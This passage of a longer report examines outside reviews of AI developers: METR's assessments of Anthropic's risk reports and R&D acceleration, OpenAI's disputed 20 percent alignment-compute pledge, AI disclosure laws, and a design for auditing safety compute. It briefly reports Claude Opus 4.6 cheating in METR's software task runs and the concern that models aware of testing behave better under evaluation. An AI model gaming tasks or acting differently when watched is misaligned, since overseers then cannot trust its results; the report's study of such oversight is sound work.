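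METR fixed that problem in its next review by publishing two versions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic delivered on February 11, and a second document covers the revision Anthropic sent on March 3. METR recommended reading the first. Readers can compare the two to see which objections Anthropic addressed.

METR again saw the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also had evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks, in which it had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR had not tested or checked the two models in the same way. A reviewer that can run its own tests on a product depends less on what the company provides.

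METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections to the evidence. First, a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than elsewhere, and METR thought Anthropic had not examined this closely enough. Second, Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

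METR added that it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

The revised report addressed two of METR's significant objections and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had originally argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from one stage of training, but METR pointed out that they could also arise at other stages.

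METR also reviewed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought that publishing them would do the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though it would have released part of one passage. It also corrected some of the reasons Anthropic gave for the removals. Anthropic had withheld four passages as intellectual property, but METR said that one of them contained none and was only commercially sensitive. Readers of 3M's 1975 report had no outside opinion on whether the company needed to keep the country and the manager secret.

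### An adverse opinion in May 2026

METR's third review was the first to find that Anthropic had not adequately supported its main conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that models able to do AI research could each help build a stronger successor faster than people could make them safe.

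METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a flaw in Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

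Five of the sixteen participants first chose an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

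The miscount was small and didn't change METR's view of the risk. But no outsider could have found the mistake, because the published sentence looked normal.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Models could also be dangerous if they sped up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. METR recommended that Anthropic report more direct measures, such as how efficient its training methods were becoming and how much it was spending on different parts of its research.

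METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of science after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original report. METR again published two versions of its review, and the updated one took into account two corrections to the wording that it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one person had not answered directly, and would describe its software improvements as "modest". METR kept its main objections to the survey and the argument in both versions.

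### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time it did not start from an Anthropic report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes its access to internal data as unprecedented.

METR's list of what it could examine, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, includes test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, the computing power used for training, spending on AI agents, staff numbers, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews with key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data for METR and did some of the analysis. METR therefore saw far more than before, but still depended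 on Anthropic for most of its evidence.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear definition of success.

Part of the evidence was an index Anthropic uses to track its models' test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range is wider, presumably because the interval doesn't account for whether the tests measure the right things. METR said it might be overestimating the acceleration, for example because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually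 slow. It said it might also be underestimating the acceleration, among other reasons because there were signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

An outsider could not have reached this result from public information. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models fit a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise steady progress. The continuing acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which the company finished training between July and October.

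METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It thought most of the acceleration by October probably came from using AI in research, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Employees who used the most capable internal model told Anthropic and METR that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. That figure is hard to compare with a doubling of overall progress. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR had warned in May, or they may write code much faster but still have to wait for experiments to finish. In either case, a report based only on a staff survey could have been badly wrong.

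METR found no significant evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its answer. It might have reached a different conclusion after a shorter investigation.

METR had not expected the main estimate, which is one reason to trust it. It wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Its staff still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most of those working on the project accepted a figure of about two.

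### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Anthropic had given a more modest account in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to the summary in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position was that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

METR reviewed two sections of this report. The first review came out on October 20, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes it as questioning the company's methods but agreeing that the risk was low. The second review, on automated research, came out on November 5, the same day as METR's own investigation. For the second review, METR read the public report, a private version, and other internal data. KSL quotes the review's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

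METR's estimate of a doubling does not by itself contradict what Anthropic said in August. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to July 15, and METR's figure is for October. The conclusion that KSL quotes is more damaging to Anthropic because it concerns the August report itself.

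The understatement may have been an honest mistake. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes a warning in one of Anthropic's securities filings that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so the company might not recognize a major acceleration until afterward. But anyone who relied on the public report in August would have underestimated how fast Anthropic's technology was advancing.

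### Who controlled the text

Anthropic could check every review before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's exact powers and their effect changed over time.

| Publication | Anthropic's power over the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Check before publication, which METR understood as protecting confidential information | Nothing |
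| March 2026 review | Redaction and a general right of veto | Some detail from one minor objection, which METR reworded |
| May 2026 review | Redaction and a general right of veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 investigation | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The veto was the most worrying of these powers because a company could use it to suppress an adverse opinion. Anthropic had a reason to use it in May but did not. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published.

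In November, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions on risk. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the rest, but METR could say whether the company had removed anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR had submitted a full report of about a hundred pages. The public version includes a table showing which important pieces of evidence METR could and could not discuss.

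Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

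The argument about a roadmap is better than most reasons companies have given for secrecy, because an explanation of how to double the pace of AI research could be very useful to a competitor. But it would also justify removing anything that merely helps Anthropic stay ahead, and the public can't tell the two kinds of material apart.

METR wrote that readers could not easily judge the evidence for themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions. They therefore had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for such an important question. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. Other experts might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5 from the same data.

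### The threshold in the securities filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that November, so it also had to describe its business and risks in a registration statement filed with the SEC. Investors can generally sue more easily over a false statement in such a document than over one in a voluntary safety report.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. In an amended registration statement on November 2, the company said it might imminently meet this threshold. Infobae reports that Anthropic based this on internal estimates and on what it expected from future models, not current ones. METR published its findings three days later. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the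 threshold, again because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR's investigation may have influenced that change, but it can't have been the only cause, since Anthropic had said it was close before METR published anything. Less than a week before Anthropic announced the price range for its shares, the investigation gave investors an outside estimate to compare with the company's wording.

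### Who can require a review

Under the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted earlier in 2026, an outside review was compulsory only in rare cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review was required only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and if Anthropic itself considered its report "significantly redacted".

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave some power over reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management that helps choose the company's directors. The Trust can now request an external review of any risk report. Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer and brief the Trust regularly. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, so nobody yet knows how the company would respond to an unwelcome request.

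Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the Trust would elect a majority of Anthropic's board after the share sale. But Anthropic's seven founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Anthropic can also amend its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives the Trust the right to request reviews. Version 3.2 introduced that right, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, ten weeks later.

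METR accepts no payment for its reviews and is funded by donations, which makes it more independent than a law firm hired by the company it is investigating. In August 2026 it said that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. However, AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free in its research. It also needs their permission to see anything confidential. A reviewer that depends on being invited back has some reason to be lenient, although METR's findings in May and November suggest that it has mostly resisted that pressure.

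Anthropic has since agreed to better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction but can't reveal what it covers.

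McCandlish said that the November investigation was separate from this arrangement, so it doesn't show how the narrower redaction rule will work. Other reviewers have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

### After an adverse opinion

An adverse opinion from METR apparently has no automatic consequence, so Anthropic decides what to do next. No court or regulator backs the opinion the way the SEC did at Barwick, and it doesn't trigger the appointment of someone with stronger powers, as happened at Hollinger.

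So far Anthropic has usually responded to the reviews, but it has chosen how. After the May review it was expected to correct its wording, and its next major risk report understated the acceleration. After the November findings, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress and take new steps on safety and security. Anthropic had already said in its November 2 filing that it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in charge of developing its most advanced models.

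Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should see METR's full report. If they read it in private, people outside both organizations could check METR's conclusions against the evidence without giving competitors the details Anthropic wants to protect.

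## OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge and what AI developers must disclose now

METR could examine Anthropic's internal data because the company gave it access. Nobody outside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had comparable access when a dispute began over the company's best-known safety promise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that a fifth of the computing power it had secured would go to research on controlling very advanced AI. Less than a year later, people familiar with the work told a reporter that the research team had never received anything close to that.

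### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), would lead it. They hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years.

The announcement contained two versions of the pledge. In the first, directly after introducing the team, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the second, it dedicated the same amount "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the first version would reasonably have thought that the new team would get all of the pledged compute.

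The words "secured to date" make the pledge much smaller than it sounds. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had bought or contracted for by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. Suppose it had secured 100 million chip-hours by then, and so had promised 20 million to alignment research. If it used 50 million chip-hours in the first year and tripled its use every year, it would use 2 billion over the four years of the pledge. OpenAI could then keep its promise by using 1 percent of that compute for alignment.

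The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the compute in the final year. The four years end in July 2027, so on the last reading OpenAI still has time to deliver.

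### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything near 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and the team got far less than it had expected. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

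Five sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence when Altman returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

Two former members of the team have supported this account under their own names. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) testified to the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

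Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a figure in an investigation that drew on memos by OpenAI staff, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). By Tech Brew's summary, they found that the pledge amounted to about 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

That summary leaves out what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team in the example above got 1 to 2 million chip-hours. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI used in the first year, the team got 0.5 to 1 million. An even schedule would have required 5 million chip-hours a year for alignment, so both figures are far too low unless other teams were doing most of the alignment work or OpenAI planned to catch up later.

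The age of the hardware matters too. If an old chip does a third as many operations in an hour as a new one, a team with 3 percent of the chip-hours, all on old chips, has only about 1 percent of the computing power.

The evidence that the team got much less than 20 percent is strong, because anonymous sources, named researchers and a later investigation all support this claim. These sources may not be fully independent, since the team was small and the reporters could have spoken to some of the same people. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, because the promise was loosely worded.

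### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter dated July 22, 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). If it did not plan to, they asked what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research.

This wording let OpenAI answer yes without giving a percentage. OpenAI replied nine days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company promised to keep allocating 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI also wrote that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team. It gave no figure for what it had spent so far.

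The original announcement only partly supports that reading. In it, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute to aligning superintelligence, but also that the new team's work was in addition to the company's existing efforts to make current models safer and prevent misuse. If OpenAI now counts those efforts toward the 20 percent, it could fulfill much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

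### Why outsiders could not settle it

The researchers and OpenAI could both be telling the truth. The team may have received 1 or 2 percent while other teams did work that OpenAI classified as safety, or OpenAI may have planned to provide most of the compute later. An outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured on July 5, 2023, how much of it OpenAI has since used for safety, and which work it counted as safety. OpenAI has not published any of this.

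Internal records alone might not be enough to show whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because there is no accepted rule for deciding whether an experiment that makes a model both safer and more useful counts as safety research. OpenAI apparently did not give its own team a rule either. By contrast, investigators at Hollinger could compare the payments with what the board had approved, and those at Toshiba could apply accounting rules.

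The people who knew most also had good reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later told the senators, when the team no longer existed, that it would generally not enforce the ban on criticism.

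The senators' letter was a request, not a subpoena. As a private company, OpenAI also had no obligation to publish accounts, and no auditor or review committee was examining the pledge.

### The review of Altman's dismissal

OpenAI did commission one outside investigation in this period, but on a different subject, Altman's dismissal. The board dismissed him on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four days later, the company agreed to take him back in a deal that replaced most of the board.

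Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of what had happened. OpenAI (2023) announced on December 8 that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale, the successor to the firm that had worked for Enron's special committee. Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in Altman's dismissal, but they had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought him back, and a damaging finding could have restarted the crisis they were there to end.

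WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had caused Altman's dismissal. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers but too hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

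WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. In that statement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candor, but the summary omits two things readers needed to know: what he had allegedly failed to tell the directors and whether the lawyers thought the accusation was true.

The summary also says WilmerHale found that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns" about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. This finding is about the directors' motives, so it doesn't show that the lawyers checked OpenAI's statements to investors and found them accurate. The summary doesn't mention the compute pledge, although according to most of Kahn's sources the team's problems were getting worse during WilmerHale's review. The omission was not necessarily an oversight, because the firm's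 task was to explain the dismissal.

It is unclear whether a full report exists. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) states that the lawyers submitted one but OpenAI chose not to publish it. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, says the review never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary fits the second account better, since it mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times.

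Outsiders are worse off if WilmerHale never wrote a report than if it wrote one that was kept secret. A court can order a company to hand over a report, and a later board can release it, but lawyers' notes are harder to obtain and interpret. Supermicro's shareholders, by contrast, knew that their committee had written something down.

A lawsuit may have brought out some of the underlying evidence. Eslinger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, reports that a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Elon Musk documents about Altman's dismissal. Musk was challenging OpenAI's plans to change its corporate structure and had argued that the documents were relevant to his claims. Such an order gives documents to the opposing party, and the public sees them only if they come up in court.

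### What the laws require

Since 2023, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. As enacted, none of these laws requires developers to disclose how they divide their compute among uses or how much they spend on safety.

| Law | Compute | Division among uses | Safety spending | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
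| EU AI Act | Training compute of each covered model | No | No | Regulators |
| California's SB 53 | No figure required | No | No | The public, with some reports only to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | No figure required | No | No | The public and the state |
| US securities law | Costs and contracts, if material | Only if material | Only if material | Investors and the public |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their use of compute. The developer of a general-purpose model must document the computing power used to train it, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national regulator on request. It must also notify the Commission if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". These duties began to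 apply to new models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later. A developer that supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A regulator with this documentation still could not have checked OpenAI's pledge, because training compute covers only what went into a particular model. It leaves out the compute used to answer customers' questions and to do most research that doesn't contribute to a finished model, including much alignment research. Regulators also have to keep the documentation confidential.

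Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate staff, money and compute. But the code sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish the amounts.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

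SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. This could arguably cover claims about safety compute, since a company that says it uses a fifth of its compute to control dangerous AI is describing how it manages the risk. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company with a pledge as vague as OpenAI's could argue that it had interpreted the wording differently. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

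New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The agreed version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws and ordered the Justice Department the same month to challenge some of them in court.

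### What investors can learn

US securities law has no rules specifically about AI compute or safety. A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts, including its total research and development costs, and describe its material risks and commitments, which would normally include large contracts for chips or data centers. These disclosures can show roughly how much a developer spends on computing, but not how many chip-hours each research team receives.

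Safety spending may be too small to count as material. The public learned of OpenAI's total spending for 2025 from a Financial Times report, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), which put it at $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion. A safety budget of $100 million would have been 0.3 percent of that spending. In 1976 the SEC allowed Company C not to disclose payments that related to about 0.1 percent of its business.

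But size isn't the only test, as the SEC's rule on payments hidden from the board showed. A false claim about a small safety budget might likewise matter to investors if it showed that managers were willing to mislead, or if the company's reputation for safety helped it win customers.

When a company must disclose information also depends on whether its shares are publicly traded. In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to list their shares (*What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*). SpaceX, which operates the chatbot Grok, was due to list that week. A confidential filing initially goes only to the SEC, but the company must publish it at least fifteen days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Private companies don't have to publish regular reports, though they can be liable for fraud if they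 lie to people who buy their shares.

Once a registration statement takes effect, investors can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies often have for forecasts and plans does not cover initial public offerings. A company would therefore have a strong reason to define the 20 percent before repeating OpenAI's 2023 pledge in a registration statement, and an equally strong reason to leave the pledge out.

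### What developers volunteer

Developers sometimes publish more than the law requires, but they choose which figures to give. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a figure that looks much like the one in its 2023 pledge. According to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, the company's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. Xataka wrote in its headline that AI companies were already devoting 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems, but the article corrects this.

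The difference is large. If the monitored models use 30 of every 100 chip-hours, monitoring them adds 6, which is less than 6 percent of the new total. The published figure is still one of the more useful ones a developer has released about the resources safety work uses, because it covers a specific activity and OpenAI says what the percentage is measured against. A reader would also need the total computing used by the monitored models to calculate how much OpenAI uses for monitoring.

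OpenAI has also started publishing the "perplexity" of its models over time, which measures how well they predict text and which the company considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes this as competitively sensitive information that the company released to encourage shared standards. It adds that in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work. The company says it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards, so even AI companies evidently have trouble finding out what their competitors do about safety.

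Securities filings can contain safety information too, such as Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments focus on the alignment and safeguards of OpenAI's models, not on how the company divides its compute.

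Apollo's terms are fairly good on redaction. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter on employees' statements. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In 2024 almost everything the public knew about the missing compute came from employees. Under these terms, an assessor who heard the same complaints would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or the allocation records to publish them.

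## A review committee for compute use and safety spending: design and objections

Nobody appears to have proposed a special review committee to investigate what an AI developer says about its compute or safety spending. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) comes closest, proposing that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development would depend on such checks, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on chips that nobody was monitoring.

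Six AI companies have agreed to something closer to a review committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should name an independent board committee that receives reports from an internal team and an outside evaluator and makes sure the company fixes any problems. But that committee would oversee the controls on AI models, such as those meant to stop a model from hacking other systems. A committee that investigates suspected misreporting would need a different design, most of which could come from the cases since 1974.

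### Four figures for the same work

Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips and uses them 80 percent of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 701 million chip-hours, half of which go to research. The developer says it used 70 million chip-hours for safety and announces that safety received 20 percent of its compute.

Only 17.5 million of those hours went to work with no product purpose, such as studying whether models hide their goals. The other 52.5 million went to work that made the models safer but also more useful to customers, such as training them to follow instructions more reliably.

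| What counts as safety | Chip-hours | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work with a safety benefit | 70 million | 20% | 10% |
| Only work with no product purpose | 17.5 million | 5% | 2.5% |

The company can keep perfectly accurate records and still choose among four percentages, the largest of which is eight times the smallest.

News organizations have already confused figures like these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI developers make three measurements public, including how they divide their compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute and research driven by AI used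 about 12 percent. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that Anthropic devoted between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to "safety monitoring". Scripps apparently combined two unrelated figures into a range, and it left out that both were shares of research compute. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, as in the invented example, safety work would have received about 3 percent of the total.

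A definition also has to be hard for a company to evade by relabeling its work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. They want companies to shift compute away from such research, which would give a company a strong reason to call it something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

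This rule is a good defense against relabelling, because a company can't get product work counted as safety work by describing its safety benefits. But a company that gets credit only for the 17.5 million hours has less reason to do the other 52.5 million, some of which may prevent serious accidents. A review committee could avoid this problem by publishing both figures and describing the work counted only in the larger one.

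Safety spending in dollars is even easier to inflate. If a chip-hour costs the developer $2 and sells for $4, the developer can value the same 70 million hours at $140 million or $280 million. The committee should value compute at cost and list salaries and outside grants separately so that nothing is counted twice.

Counting staff isn't much easier. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* describes an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched public profiles and found 373 people working full time on safety at four AI developers, about 3 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff was far too low because safety was part of all its key teams, but it didn't offer another number. A committee could ask employees how they divided their time, though those who know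 what the figures are for may overstate their safety work.

### Checking a sample of chip-hours

A committee couldn't examine every computing job behind the 70 million hours, so it would have to sample them. It should select chip-hours at random rather than jobs, so that the largest jobs have the best chance of being selected.

Suppose the company logged 1,000 safety jobs. Ten of them used about 50 million chip-hours in total, and the other 990 used about 20 million. If those ten were really product work, the company would have mislabelled more than 70 percent of the chip-hours but only 1 percent of the jobs. A random sample of 400 jobs would include about four of the mislabelled ones, and the committee might conclude that the records were 99 percent accurate. If the committee instead sampled 400 chip-hours at random, nearly 290 would come from the mislabelled jobs.

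Suppose the committee samples 400 chip-hours and finds that 48 of them, or 12 percent, belonged to work with no real safety benefit. The standard error, which measures how much such a result varies by chance, is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true share of mislabelled hours is probably between about 9 and 15 percent. The company would then have overstated its safety compute by roughly 6 to 11 million chip-hours, and safety work's share of research compute would be 17 or 18 percent instead of the reported 20 percent.

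Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects that they don't count as capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by compute. This would show outsiders what kind of work a company calls safety, but 30 is too few to measure the error rate precisely. If four of the 30 descriptions were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent.

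The range accounts only for chance in which jobs were sampled. If all the reviewers misunderstand what a certain kind of experiment is for, they will make the same mistake in a larger sample. Two people should therefore classify each job separately, and the committee should publish how often they disagreed.

### Why the total is easier to check than the purpose

Other companies hold evidence of a developer's total compute. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 United Nations brief, notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. When a developer buys 100,000 chips or rents them from a cloud company, its suppliers therefore have their own records of the transaction, which investigators can compare with the developer's.

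Electricity use provides another check. Suppose that a chip and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatts while working and 0.4 kilowatts while idle. The developer's 701 million working hours and 175 million idle hours should then use about 911 million kilowatt-hours. If the power company billed for 1,100 million, the extra electricity could have run the chips for about 157 million more working hours, over twice the compute that the company says it used for safety. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as an inefficient cooling system, but the committee would know to ask about it.

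Invoices and electricity bills cannot show what a chip was used for. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better code may take the same chips, software and power. The purpose can also change later if a product team finds a use for the results of a safety experiment.

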